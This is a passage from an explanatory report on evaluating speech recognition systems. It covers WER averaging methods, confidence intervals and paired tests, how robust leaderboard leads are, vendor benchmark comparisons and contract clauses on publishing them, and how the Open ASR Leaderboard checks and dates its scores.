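| Set 2, voice command | 20 | 1 | 2 | 5% | 10% |
| **Pooled over all words** | | | | **6.2%** | 7.3% |
| **Mean over recordings** | | | | 10.0% | **9.0%** |
| **Macro-average over sets** | | | | 11.0% | **8.5%** |

A scores better when the evaluator pools the errors, because the lecture contains 90% of the words. B scores better under the other two methods because they give the phone call more weight.

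The method of averaging can also change the ranking of real systems. A plain average over Du and colleagues' seven test sets, leaving out the development sets, puts the largest NeMo model slightly ahead of Microsoft's service, at 7.51% to 7.62%. Weighting each set by its hours of audio, which comes close to pooling, puts Microsoft ahead, at 9.58% to 10.98%. The two LibriSpeech sets, where NeMo does very well, supply two of the seven scores but only a tenth of the audio. NeMo is far behind on accented VoxPopuli, which makes up a quarter of the audio.

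Pooling within a test set is usually the best choice, because a mean over recordings lets one wrong word in a two-word command count as much as dozens of errors in a long answer. Pooling across test sets is harder to justify, because it gives larger sets more weight, and their sizes reflect developers' decisions rather than how often users need each kind of speech transcribed. GigaSpeech, for example, has nearly seven times as much test audio as LibriSpeech clean. A macro-average weights every set equally, which may not suit a particular user either. If the evaluator publishes the score for each set, readers can apply their own weights.

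### How much a score could vary by chance

A test set is only a sample of the speech that a system might have to transcribe. If each of *N* words had the same chance *p* of being wrong, independently of all the others, the standard error of the WER would be

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

LibriSpeech clean has about 52,600 reference words. For a WER of 2%, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 52,600), or about 0.06 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it would run from roughly 1.9% to 2.1%.

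A confidence interval that treats word errors as independent is too narrow. One misheard word makes the next more likely to be wrong, and a strong accent or poor microphone affects the recognition of everything a speaker says. LibriSpeech's test-clean set has 2,620 clips but only 40 speakers, and an evaluator learns much less from 65 more clips of one of them than from one clip each of 65 new people.

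The bootstrap measures uncertainty without assuming that words are independent. A program draws recordings at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has as many as the original set. It calculates the WER of this sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. In a blockwise bootstrap, the program draws whole groups, such as all the clips from one speaker, so related errors stay together.

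Liu and Peng (2022), in *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation*, compared these methods on LibriSpeech clean with two systems whose WERs were 3.77% and 3.25%. The top row applies the simple formula to their result for comparison:

| What the method treats as independent | Interval for the system at 3.77% | Interval for the difference of −0.52 points |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 3.61% to 3.93% | – |
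| Clips | 3.54% to 4.00% | −0.67 to −0.35 |
| Groups of similar clips from one speaker | 3.41% to 4.14% | −0.70 to −0.34 |
| Speakers | 3.33% to 4.23% | −0.71 to −0.32 |

The interval based on speakers is almost three times as wide as the one based on words. If the same ratio held for a WER of 2%, the interval would run from about 1.7% to 2.3%.

Liu and Peng prefer to group clips with similar content, using a program that compares the meaning of the reference texts. They consider the speaker-based interval wider than necessary. But their method treats a speaker's errors on different topics as independent, even though the same accent and microphone affect them all. The speaker-based interval therefore seems safer.

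### Comparing two systems on the same recordings

The interval for the difference between the two systems is much narrower than the interval for one system alone, because a difficult speaker raises both WERs and much of this shared effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. With both systems tested on the same speakers, the margin of error for the difference is about 0.2 points. If they had been tested on separate sets of 40 speakers, it would have been about 0.64 points, too large to establish that a gap of 0.52 is real.

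The standard paired test in speech recognition is the matched-pairs test that Gillick and Cox proposed for connected speech in *Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms* (1989). It compares systems on short segments instead of single words. They also considered McNemar's test, which requires each error to be independent and so suits systems that recognize isolated words. NIST's scoring tools include a program that runs the matched-pairs test, and ISIP's software tutorial *Scoring* demonstrates it.

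The textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* explains the calculation. The program first cuts the text wherever both systems got the words right. For each of the *n* segments in between, it subtracts system B's errors from system A's to get a difference *Z*. It then divides the average difference by its standard error:

*W* = mean(*Z*) / (σ / √*n*)

σ is the standard deviation of the differences. If the systems are equally good, *W* should be close to 0. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 would occur by chance only about 5% of the time.

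In the chapter's example, a short passage has four such segments, with differences of 2, −1, −1 and 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so *W* is 0.25 / (1.5 / 2) = 0.33, which is no evidence that B is better. The test needs more than 50 segments. With 400 segments and the same mean and standard deviation, *W* would be 3.33, and chance alone would produce a value that large less than once in a thousand tests.

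This test still assumes that the segments are independent. The chapter's justification is that recognizers tend to rely on language models that use only the previous two words, so a few correct words are enough to make the errors on either side independent. This doesn't describe Whisper well, because it can use all the text in a 30-second window and sometimes text from the previous window. Cutting the text into segments also doesn't remove the dependence between errors caused by a speaker's accent.

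The blockwise bootstrap deals with both problems if the blocks are large enough. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, tested it on simulated error counts with a true difference of 0.5 points. A correct 95% interval should include the true difference in about 95% of simulations. When errors were independent, the ordinary bootstrap's interval included it in 94.1% of simulations. With blocks of 30 related clips, that share fell to 78.1% for a correlation of 0.05 and 41.2% for a correlation of 0.4. For the blockwise bootstrap, it stayed between 94.0% and 95.9% in every condition.

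They also compared two of Facebook's systems on AMI meetings, treating each speaker in each meeting as a block. The improved system's WER was 1.80 points lower, with a standard error of 0.067 points using the ordinary bootstrap and 0.153 using the blockwise one. This improvement is clearly real either way. An improvement of 0.2 points would have looked significant with the ordinary bootstrap, at three standard errors, but not with the blockwise one, at 1.3.

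These figures allow a rough check of the small gaps at the top of a leaderboard. If the difference between two systems had a standard error of 0.1 points on each of eight test sets, as it did on LibriSpeech clean, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of 0.1 / √8, or about 0.035 points, and a margin of error of about 0.07 points. The gaps of 0.05 points between the top three systems in March 2026 are smaller than that, and most of the leaderboard's test sets are harder and probably noisier than LibriSpeech clean.

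### How many leaderboard differences hold up

A model can also have the best average because of one or two test sets. Oh (2026) argues in *Position* that researchers who call a model "state of the art" imply more than a slightly better average. Readers expect the improvement to be meaningful, to appear on most test sets and not to depend on a few of them. Oh checked these three expectations on ten public leaderboards, including the Open ASR Leaderboard.

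For the speech leaderboard, Oh collected the scores of 39 models on eight English test sets as of 30 October 2025, then compared the 20 best models with each other. This gives 190 pairs. In each pair, the model with the lower average WER has to pass three checks. The table also applies them to NeMo's 0.11-point lead over Microsoft in the plain average of Du and colleagues' seven sets:

| Check | Requirement | NeMo's lead over Microsoft | Leaderboard pairs that fail |
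|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | The average gap exceeds 0.2 standard deviations of the gaps on the individual sets | 0.02, fails | 30.0% |
| Win rate | The leader has the lower WER on more than 60% of the sets | 4 of 7 sets, fails | 34.7% |
| Breakdown point | Reversing the order requires removing more than 20% of the sets | 1 of 7 sets, fails | 32.1% |

With eight test sets, the leading model in a pair passes the last two checks if it wins on at least five sets and stays ahead whichever set is removed. This isn't a very demanding standard, but 87 of the 190 pairs (46%) fail at least one of the three checks. Oh's reported results don't show whether the first-place model's 0.11-point lead over the second passed.

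The speech leaderboard had the fourth-lowest failure rate of the ten leaderboards, but leads among its best models may be less secure than the overall figure suggests. Oh did not publish a breakdown by rank for speech, but on a leaderboard for language models, 53% of pairs among the top 10 failed at least one check, compared with 39% among the top 20.

Oh also reports that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard significance test, found a difference in only 9% of the speech pairs. The models in the other 91% may still differ in quality, because the usual form of the test is very hard to pass with only eight test sets. A model that wins on seven sets passes only if the gap on the eighth is among the three smallest. The small number of sets also limits Oh's thresholds. Lowering the required win rate from 60% to 50% changed nothing for speech, because both rules require five wins out of eight.

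Oh recommends wording such as "achieves lowest average error", along with the win rate, because averages do not establish general superiority. In response to the objection that engineers with a deadline just need the model with the best average, Oh agrees that averages are useful for finding good models. Anyone who can calculate the average already has the scores needed for the win rate. A model that loses on half the sets may be a specialist, and a buyer whose recordings resemble the sets it loses on should choose another one.

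### Errors shared by a whole pipeline

Resampling the recordings or leaving out a test set shows how much a result depends on the data. Neither can reveal a fault in the scoring rules, because the same rules apply to every sample. If a normalizer mishandles phone numbers, it does so in every bootstrap sample, and the interval can be narrow and far from the true value. More audio makes this worse by narrowing the interval further. The same applies to errors in the reference transcripts and to test recordings that were in one of the models' training data.

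On Voice Code Bench, the test of 300 workplace recordings mentioned earlier, the Open ASR Leaderboard lists a WER near 10% for both Whisper large-v3 and Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026), the paper that describes the test, reports 5.8% for Whisper and 9.3% for Parakeet. The paper's scoring program accepts either the spoken or the written form of each phone number, file path or other exact value, so "212-555-0100" and the same number in words both count as correct. Differences in how the two teams ran the models could also affect the scores. A significance test would probably find a clear difference between the paper's two scores but not between the leaderboard's.

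One of the paper's main findings also weakened after the scoring rule changed. In the first version, with 12 systems, the correlation between WER and the share of exact values recovered was −0.73, meaning that systems with a lower WER usually recovered more values. In the second version, with the new WER and 19 systems, it was −0.28. The researchers changed the scoring and the list of systems at the same time, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

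The best protection is to score the same transcripts under several reasonable sets of rules and check whether the order of the systems changes. A confidence interval for the scores under each set shows the uncertainty from the recordings, and the spread between sets shows how much the scores depend on the rules.

### Measures that weight important words

Some measures, unlike WER, don't treat all words equally. sclite has long had an option to weight words individually, but someone has to choose the weights. Apple's measure relies on people to identify major errors, such as misspelled names or mistakes that change the meaning, and ignores fillers and alternative spellings. On 800 podcast segments with an average WER of 9.2%, the rate of major errors was 1.4%. This is probably closer to a reader's impression of the transcripts, but the human judging makes the measure expensive to repeat for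 every new model.

Voice Code Bench, which joined the Open ASR Leaderboard in December 2026, checks whether systems transcribe exact values correctly. Zhong and Bezzam report that Whisper leads Parakeet by 8.5 points, which would be about six standard errors if every value were independent. The true uncertainty is larger because each recording contains about five values and the recordings come from only 85 speakers, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

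A language model judges whether someone could recover each value from the transcript. "212 555 0104" passes even though it lacks hyphens, but "dry run" fails if the speaker dictated the command option "--dry-run", and "500 micrograms" fails if the correct value is "500 mg". The leaderboard uses a fixed version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B as the judge, while Baumgartner and colleagues used GPT-5.5, but the results hardly differ. Whisper scored 87.31% on the leaderboard and 87.6% in the paper, and Parakeet scored 78.81% and 78.6%. For these two models, the new measure was therefore easier to reproduce than WER.

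People agreed with the judge, GPT-5.5, on all 200 decisions they checked, but with a sample of that size, its true error rate could be as high as about 1.5%. The paper's top two systems, OpenAI's gpt-live-transcribe and ElevenLabs Scribe v2, recovered 91.8% and 91.6% of the values, too small a difference to rank one above the other.

Baumgartner and colleagues also count the share of recordings in which a system gets every value right. Whisper did so in 54.3% of recordings and Parakeet in 37.3%, while the best result was 68.7%. Web addresses and commands were the hardest, and a typical system got only about half of them right.

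The choice of measure can change which system is best for a buyer. AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro had the lowest WER for uploaded files, 4.3%, but ranked twelfth of 19 by share of exact values, at 84.5%. OpenAI's gpt-live-transcribe had a WER of 5.9% and the highest share of exact values. AssemblyAI's lower WER may be more useful for meeting notes, but a company that copies account numbers from calls into a database would be better off with OpenAI's service.

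## Comparisons published by vendors and contract terms on publishing results

Many comparisons that buyers see come from companies that sell one of the systems compared. ElevenLabs' *Introducing Scribe v2* reports that its Scribe v2 transcription service has the lowest WER recorded on industry-standard benchmarks. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-1.5 Model Card* (2026) reports a lower WER for Microsoft's service than for Scribe v2. In AssemblyAI's *Pre-recorded speech recognition, measured against the field* (2026), AssemblyAI's new model beats Scribe v2 on six of seven averages. Each company chose its own recordings, languages and scoring rules, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other.

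A vendor can outscore its rivals without falsifying anything, by choosing which languages to test. Microsoft tests its models on FLEURS, a multilingual set of read sentences. It averaged scores over 25 languages for *MAI-Transcribe-1* in April 2026, 43 for version 1.5 in June and 60 for *MAI-Transcribe-2* in September, each time the number that the model supported. Mistral AI's *Voxtral Transcribe 2* uses ten. A company can reasonably leave out languages that its model can't transcribe, but this excludes those where a rival with broader coverage would win easily.

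Headlines can also overstate the results. Microsoft announced its September model as "the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model in the world", but the same announcement lists it as second for WER on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. It ranks first on FLEURS, in tests that Microsoft ran itself.

### Published scores for Scribe v2 and Whisper large-v3

The table below lists scores for the commercial service Scribe v2 and the open model Whisper large-v3. None come from the developers, because ElevenLabs illustrates its claim with a FLEURS chart but gives no figures, settings or normalizer in the text, and OpenAI's Whisper paper is older than large-v3. The competitors' scores come from Microsoft and AssemblyAI. Another source, Superwhisper, has a different commercial interest because its app offers Scribe v2 to users. The independent scores come from Srivastav and colleagues'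 leaderboard and from Artificial Analysis, whose results appear in The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* and Artificial Analysis' *Microsoft has released MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026).

| Tester | Test data | Date | Stated settings and normalizer | Scribe v2 | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI | FLEURS, 43 languages | June 2026 | None | 5.53% | – |
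| AssemblyAI | FLEURS and Common Voice, 9 languages | By September 2026 | Defaults, language detected automatically; Whisper's normalizer | 6.7% | – |
| AssemblyAI | 10 English sets, cleaned references | September 2026 | Same | 6.4% | – |
| AssemblyAI | 17 English sets, verbatim references | September 2026 | Same | 7.2% | – |
| Superwhisper | 8 sets, including AMI and Earnings22 | August 2026 | None | 7.5% | – |
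| Srivastav and colleagues | 8 English sets, short clips | March 2026 | Public scripts; normalizer close to Whisper's | 5.83% | 7.44% |
| Srivastav and colleagues | English, long recordings | March 2026 | Same | 7.32% | 11.2% |
| Srivastav and colleagues | 5 European languages | March 2026 | Public scripts | 2.67% | 4.81% |
| Artificial Analysis | AA-WER v2.0 | February 2026 | Own rules, based on Whisper's | 2.3% | 4.2% |
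| Artificial Analysis | AA-WER | June 2026 | Same, with later changes | 2.2% | – |

Scribe v2's WER ranges from 2.2% to 7.5%. Much of that spread arises because Artificial Analysis corrected its reference transcripts, which lowered most systems' scores by several points, and because Microsoft's average covers many languages that are harder to transcribe than the five European ones on the leaderboard.

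The style of the reference transcripts also explains part of the difference. AssemblyAI has two webinar test sets with the same name, one with cleaned references and one with verbatim references. OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe does better than Scribe v2 on the cleaned set, with a WER of 6.5% against 9.9%, but worse on the verbatim set, with 7.6% against 3.5%. A sample from Common Voice suggests why. The speaker stumbles over a word and Scribe v2 writes "cl-cy-cyclists", which counts as an error because the reference contains only the sentence the speaker was reading.

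Other differences can't be explained from what the testers have published. On AMI meetings, Scribe v2 has a WER of 10.1% in AssemblyAI's test and 11.0% in Superwhisper's. AssemblyAI used the headset recordings. The name of Superwhisper's test run contains "esb", so it probably used ESB's copy of AMI, which also comes from the headsets. The 0.9-point difference could come from the choice of clips, the normalizer, the service's options or a change in the service between the two tests. Someone with both sets of transcripts could probably find the cause quickly.

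The reason for Scribe v2's fall from 2.3% to 2.2% on Artificial Analysis' index is equally unclear. Its score was still 2.3% at the start of April, and Artificial Analysis changed its normalization rules later that month and again in May. ElevenLabs may also have updated the service.

Scribe v2 beats Whisper large-v3 in every independent test that includes both, so the order is fairly well established. The size of its lead is less certain because it varies by test. Scribe v2 makes 22% fewer errors on the leaderboard's short English clips, 35% fewer on its long recordings and 45% fewer on AA-WER v2.0.

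ElevenLabs' *Meet Scribe* gives an English figure of 96.7% for the older Scribe v1. It calls this a word error rate (WER), but it must be an accuracy, equivalent to a WER of 3.3%. Artificial Analysis first measured a WER of 7.7% and later, on AA-WER v2.0, 3.2%. The three figures come from different recordings, so neither the higher first result nor the close match of the second shows whether ElevenLabs' claim is correct.

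### How a vendor's choices affect its comparison

AssemblyAI's November 2026 comparison is unusually well documented. For each of 15 systems, it lists the model name, the language setting and the dates of the runs. It uses the paired bootstrap to mark differences too small to distinguish from chance. Some results are unflattering to AssemblyAI. On the English sets with cleaned references, its new model has an average error rate of 5.2%, compared with 5.0% for both its predecessor and Cohere's open model. AssemblyAI counts this difference as a tie.

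The per-language results let readers see how the choice of languages affects the average. Over nine languages, AssemblyAI's new model has an average WER of 5.2%, and Scribe v2 averages 6.7%. Nearly all of that gap comes from Hindi, where the WERs are 6.9% and 18.9%. Without Hindi, the averages are about 5.1% and 5.2%, and Scribe v2 has the lower WER in four of the eight remaining languages. This evidence gives a customer with recordings in French and Italian no reason to prefer AssemblyAI.

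Microsoft's June comparison can't be examined in the same way because the text gives only the averages, 4.86% for its own model and 5.53% for Scribe v2. Eleven of the 43 languages are Indian, and the choice of normalizer can move WER by tens of points in these languages. If the scoring rules favored Microsoft's spelling conventions by 2.6 points there, that would account for the whole gap. Microsoft doesn't name its normalizer, and it lists one rival only as "OAI-transcribe", which could be any of several OpenAI models.

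Vendors also choose how to handle failed requests. AssemblyAI leaves a system's score blank if the system returned no usable transcript for more than 10% of a test set. Otherwise, it drops the failed files and scores the rest. It measures completeness against the files scored in its own run, so a recording on which AssemblyAI's model failed would not count against that model. Test dates can also affect a comparison. AssemblyAI tested its own new model in November and its rivals' English transcription in September.

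AssemblyAI's test of live transcription for voice agents is the least even comparison. Its headline measure is the share of names, numbers, addresses and similar items that a system gets wrong. For each call, AssemblyAI gave its own model a list of up to 50 words that included the expected names and technical terms, taken from the reference transcript, while the rivals ran with default settings. AssemblyAI's model got 11.1% of the items wrong, and the best rival, Soniox, got 15.2% wrong.

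Real customers don't have that transcript in advance. Elsewhere, AssemblyAI reports an error rate of 13.2% for the same model, apparently without the word list. At that rate, its model still leads, but by 2 percentage points instead of 4. AssemblyAI describes the word list below the results, but many readers will see only the ranking. A fairer test would give the same word list to every service that accepts one.

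AssemblyAI concedes that its voice-agent run "isn't independent". The leaderboard by Srivastav and colleagues is only partly independent, because some of them work for NVIDIA, which supplied 18 of its 86 models in March 2026. Their scripts are public, so a competitor who suspects favoritism can run them.

The score a vendor publishes for a competitor can also change greatly from one edition of a comparison to the next. In July 2026, AssemblyAI reported a WER of 17.39% for Soniox, by far the worst of 11 systems. By November, the figure was 6.3%, slightly better than Scribe v2. The July average covered medical, accented, general and webinar recordings, while the November average covered a different selection. The July table also doesn't list the Soniox version, so readers can't tell whether Soniox improved, the new recordings suited it better, or something went wrong in the July test.

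### What good disclosure looks like

A good vendor comparison would let a skeptical competitor recompute the result. That requires the complete transcripts from every system, the scoring code, an exact list of test files, and the date, model version and full settings of each run. The competitor also needs to know how much effort the vendor put into setting up each rival. No release examined here provides all of this, but three from 2026 each provide a useful part:

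| | AssemblyAI, November | Inscribe, July | Petrocheilos and colleagues, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems compared | Own model and 14 others | Two Apple systems and three Whisper models | Own combined system and its two component models |
| Test recordings | Public and private | Public | Public for English, mostly private for Greek |
| Transcripts | Sample recordings | All from the Apple systems | None |
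| Scoring rules | Normalizer named | Rules described | Public leaderboard code for the English tests |
| Settings | Model names, language settings, special options | Same code as in the company's app | Language fixed to English |

The second is Inscribe's *Apple's New Speech API vs Whisper* (2026). Inscribe sells an app that includes both Apple's and OpenAI's speech recognition. Apple had published no accuracy figures for its new system, SpeechAnalyzer. On LibriSpeech, SpeechAnalyzer had a WER of 2.12% on the "clean" part and 4.56% on the "other" part. The best Whisper model in the app, Whisper-small, had 3.74% and 7.95%, and Apple's older system had 9.02% and 16.25%.

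Inscribe warns readers to be suspicious of a benchmark from a company that sells one of the systems tested, and offers two safeguards. First, anyone can download the 11,118 transcripts from the two Apple systems, each with its reference text and WER, so a reader who disagrees with how Inscribe handled contractions can rescore them without an Apple computer. Second, Inscribe compared its Whisper scores with OpenAI's. All six of Inscribe's scores were higher, by 0.11 to 0.42 points, which it attributes to a stricter normalizer and quantization.

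The second safeguard, the match with OpenAI's figures, is weaker evidence than Inscribe claims. It shows that the recordings, normalization and counting were sound, but not that Inscribe ran Apple's systems correctly, because those use different code. The test exposed a fault in that code, which never signaled to SpeechAnalyzer that a file had ended, so imports hung forever. A subtler fault could have cut off the last words of each recording without affecting the Whisper scores. The published transcripts are a better safeguard here because missing endings would be easy to spot in them.

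The downloads don't include the Whisper transcripts or a scoring program, so an outsider has to rerun Whisper to compare the systems clip by clip. Inscribe also estimates that Apple's older system would get about four times as many words wrong in an hour-long meeting. That figure comes from short audiobook clips, which are poor evidence about meetings.

Inscribe scores an empty transcript as 100% WER for that clip. Only one of its 27,795 transcriptions was empty. Scoring failures this way is better than dropping them, and it doesn't raise the WER of a reliable system.

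Petrocheilos, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2026) work for the company that sells the system they describe in *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer*, and they release no model weights, training data or internal tools. They do state that their results on Greek meetings and noisy Greek audio are not reproducible because the recordings are private, which is a rarer kind of disclosure.

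For English, the company used the public leaderboard's recordings and scoring program. It describes this comparison as "directly reproducible by anyone", which is too optimistic because outsiders have to request access to a commercial service whose model may change, and the company has published no transcripts to rescore.

Their figures also depend on which version of the data is used. The same system averages 4.96% WER over seven English sets when only Earnings22 is in a cleaned version, and 4.35% when cleaned or close-microphone versions replace three of the others. A vendor could quote either average, but Petrocheilos and colleagues print both. They add that differences of less than about one point should not count as established, because they ran each test only once. They did repeat one test, on 719 noisy English clips. The second run returned the same text for 712 of them, and WER changed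 from 14.21% to 14.15%.

In one of the company's internal tests of everyday speech, a new version of its system seemed much worse than the old one, with WER rising from 4.46% to 8.42%. The cause was a single phone number in a test of ten clips. The old version wrote it in words, as the reference did, and the new one used digits. If a rival's system had written the digits, the company would have had less reason to investigate. A vendor looks harder for scoring errors that make its own product look worse, and this can bias a comparison even if everyone involved is honest.

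Vendors can also benefit from tests that others run. AssemblyAI describes a benchmark by Coval that has public code and runs on a schedule with fixed datasets and one normalizer. The design is strong, but AssemblyAI published the article in a week when its model was the only one in Coval's "Human Parity Zone". Readers who follow such a benchmark only through vendors will hear about it mostly when those vendors' models rank well.

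### Contract terms on benchmarking

Unlike running Whisper on a user's own computer, using a commercial transcription service requires agreeing to a contract, and some contracts regulate what customers may publish about the service. A clause that restricts publishing benchmark results is often called a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database tests in the 1980s angered Oracle.

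The service terms of Amazon's cloud division, dated 11 May 2026, allow customers to test its services and publish the results without asking permission (AWS, 2026). Clause 1.8 requires customers who do so to include "all information necessary to replicate such Benchmark" in any publication and to give Amazon the same information. It also requires them to let Amazon test these customers' products and publish the results, even if the customers' own terms forbid it.

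Amazon's terms are stricter for services it labels as betas or previews. Customers may use their observations of these services only for internal evaluation, and the observations are Amazon's confidential information. A researcher can therefore publish a test of a released Amazon transcription service but not of a preview version.

Google's conditions appear to be stricter. *DeWitt Clause*, a post on Google's developer forum, quotes section 7 of Google Cloud's general service terms. Under the quoted terms, a customer may publish test results only with Google's prior written consent, and must also supply the information needed to repeat the test and allow Google to test the customer's products. Anyone acting for a very large cloud provider needs consent even to run a test. The post concerns databases, though a clause in the general terms would normally cover speech services too. Because the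 post is also undated, testers should check the current terms before relying on it.

The inclusion of Microsoft and the specialist providers in published comparisons doesn't reveal their contract terms. AssemblyAI excluded vendors whose terms prohibit competitive benchmarking but included Microsoft, ElevenLabs, Deepgram and Speechmatics, so it apparently didn't read their contracts as outright bans. Those contracts could still require consent or disclosure, and AssemblyAI doesn't say whether it asked any provider for permission.

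A consent requirement can distort the published evidence even if every published test is accurate. Suppose ten teams compare two equally good services on different recordings, and each service wins five times. If one provider permits publication only when it wins, readers see only the five tests that favor it. Confidence intervals don't correct for this, because the other five tests are missing. A ban can similarly distort rankings. AssemblyAI doesn't name the vendors it left out, so readers can't tell whether the best system in the table is the best on the market.

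A disclosure requirement like Amazon's is much better for reproducibility, since it covers what a careful tester should publish anyway. But it may conflict with the use of private test sets because, read literally, it would require anyone who publishes a score for Amazon Transcribe to release the recordings. AssemblyAI publishes Amazon Transcribe scores for several sets that it describes only in general terms, such as webinars and news broadcasts, so testers evidently don't apply the clause that strictly.

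The clause also calls for testers to provide information that Amazon doesn't supply. Neither AssemblyAI's list of systems nor the one in FA-Bench gives a model version for Amazon, so a tester who publishes all the recordings, settings and code may still be unable to say which model produced the transcripts.

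## How shared leaderboards run and check systems

A shared leaderboard puts systems from many developers through the same test under published rules, whereas a vendor that publishes its own comparison chooses the recordings, the scoring rules and the settings for its rivals' systems. Hugging Face launched the Open ASR Leaderboard in September 2023 and says it had received more than 710,000 visits by May 2026. A high rank is therefore good advertising, which gives developers a strong reason to want one.

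### From a pull request to a rank

The leaderboard's code is public, and anyone can propose a new system by opening a pull request, which is a suggested change to the code. Srivastav and colleagues and Hugging Face describe the steps that follow:

1. The contributor writes one script that runs the system on a test set and another that repeats this for every test set. The pull request contains both scripts and the scores that the contributor obtained with them.
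2. The maintainers run the scripts on their own machine and check the contributor's scores.
3. Shared code normalizes the reference transcripts and the output in the same way for every system, then counts the errors.
4. The contributor confirms the maintainers' results.
5. The maintainers update the leaderboard, which sorts the systems by their macro-average WER.

By 27 March 2026, the maintainers had accepted 29 pull requests that added a total of 56 models, and 34 others that fixed or changed something else.

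Outsiders can repeat a test of an open model with the same scripts. According to Srivastav and colleagues' instructions for contributors in the repository, a user opens the toolkit's folder and runs the model's script. Contributors who don't have the same type of GPU as the maintainers can ask the maintainers to run the test.

The maintainers' rerun catches miscopied numbers, different test recordings and more lenient normalizers. It offers less protection against unequal tuning, because the maintainers run the contributor's own script. A company that enters its own model will probably choose the decoding settings carefully, while a volunteer who enters someone else's model may leave the defaults, and both entries pass the check. A developer who thinks a script puts its model at a disadvantage can at least read the script and propose a better one.

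For a commercial service, the rerun confirms only that the service produced about the same score when the maintainers called it. The calls also cost money. The English tests in March contained about 170 hours of audio in short clips and 320 hours in long recordings. At an illustrative price of 40 cents per hour of audio, one full run would cost about $200. That is little for a company but a lot for a volunteer who wants to check several services. Providers could give testers free credits, but they would then know which accounts the test recordings come from.

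### Results in March 2026

On 27 March 2026, the leaderboard compared 86 systems, 74 of them open, on 12 datasets. Srivastav and colleagues give the number of organizations as 26, but their list names AssemblyAI twice, so the correct number is 25. These were the best open and commercial systems on each of the three tracks:

| Track | Best open model | Best commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| English, short clips | Cohere Labs Transcribe, 5.42% | Zoom Scribe v1, 5.47% |
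| English, long recordings | Cohere Labs Transcribe, 9.73% | ElevenLabs Scribe v2, 7.32% |
| German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese | Mistral AI Voxtral Small 24B, 3.70% | ElevenLabs Scribe v2, 2.67% |

Open models took eight of the top ten places on short English clips, although Cohere's lead over Zoom is too small to mean much. Commercial services have a much clearer lead on the other two tracks. Scribe v2 makes 25% fewer errors than the best open model on long recordings and 28% fewer in the five European languages.

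Only some paid services have this advantage. Google's Chirp had a WER of 13.0% on long recordings, higher than at least seven open models. Zoom's service, which ranked second on short clips, doesn't appear in the published long-form results.

The most accurate open models tend to be slow. They generate text one token at a time, often with a large language model. CTC models, which predict the text for all parts of a clip at once, are much faster, but the best of them ranked only 34th on short clips. Adding languages may also make a model less accurate in English. On the leaderboard, NVIDIA's Canary 1B covered four languages and had an English WER of 6.50%, while its successor covers 25 and had 7.15%. Parakeet TDT 0.6B's English WER rose from 6.05% to 6.32% when it went from one language to 25.

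The March finding that an open model leads on short English clips was out of date by the end of the year. Faisal (2026), in *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard*, reports an average WER of 4.39% for Cohere's new open model, released on 7 December 2026. Despite the headline, the model ranked third overall, behind two commercial services.

### Why a leaderboard score needs a date

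Rev AI's Fusion service had a WER of 5.04% on the long-form track in October 2025 and 9.54% in March 2026. A customer who saw only these two scores might think the service had become almost twice as bad.

Two open models make this explanation unlikely. Srivastav and colleagues reported long-form scores for both in November 2025, and by March both scores had risen by similar amounts. One of the models is Whisper large-v3. Its files last changed in August 2024, according to the model listing attached to Zhong and Bezzam's article, so a new version of the model can't have caused the rise.

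| System | WER, October or November 2025 | WER, March 2026 | Implied WER on the added test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rev AI Fusion | 5.04% | 9.54% | 23.0% |
| OpenAI Whisper large-v3 | 6.43% | 11.2% | 25.5% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 6.68% | 12.9% | 31.6% |

Between these dates, the maintainers added CORAAL, a collection of 159 hours of interviews with African American speakers. The leaderboard had 11 datasets in November and 12 in March, and CORAAL accounts for the difference. The long-form track previously consisted of two sets of earnings calls and one set of TED talks. If the scores on those three sets stayed the same, the new average is

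new WER = (3 × old WER + *x*) / 4

where *x* is the WER on CORAAL. For Fusion, *x* is 4 × 9.54 − 3 × 5.04, or 23.0%. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the other two models.

These implied values are plausible. In the tests by Whisper's developers described earlier, Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 19.6% on full CORAAL interviews and an NVIDIA CTC model had 25.1%. The values in the table are about six points higher for similar models, possibly because of a different selection of interviews or different normalization rules. The new test set could therefore explain the whole increase for Fusion, though a change in the normalizer or in Rev AI's service may also have raised or lowered the score somewhat. To separate these effects, we would need Fusion's score on each test set at both dates.

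In November, the open models Whisper and Parakeet had speeds (RTFx) of 68.56 and 2,793.75, and the March figures are the same after rounding. The maintainers therefore probably kept at least the speed measurements from their earlier runs. If they also kept the old transcripts for commercial services, three quarters of Fusion's March score reflects the service as it was in 2025.

The short-form scores have changed in the same way. Cohere's first Transcribe model had a WER of 5.42% in March and 6.26% in December, according to Faisal. Between those dates, the maintainers added English test sets, including the workplace recordings of Voice Code Bench. If the eight original sets and their scores stayed the same, two new sets with an average WER of 9.6% would account for the increase. On the December figures, Cohere's new model makes 30% fewer errors than the first. Comparing the new model's December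 score with the first model's March score would give a reduction of only 19%.

Adding a test set can also change the ranking. In March, Cohere led Zoom by 0.05 points on an average of eight sets, or 0.4 points summed across them. Zoom would have taken first place if the maintainers had added a ninth set on which its WER was more than 0.4 points lower than Cohere's.

The leaderboard's front page shows when the maintainers last updated it. In May 2026, the date on Srivastav and colleagues' online version was 19 April. A paper or advertisement that cites a score should give that date, the track and the test sets included in the average. A citation such as "Open ASR Leaderboard, long-form, 27 March 2026, four datasets" is enough to keep readers from comparing the score with Fusion's from October.

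### Other ways to run a leaderboard

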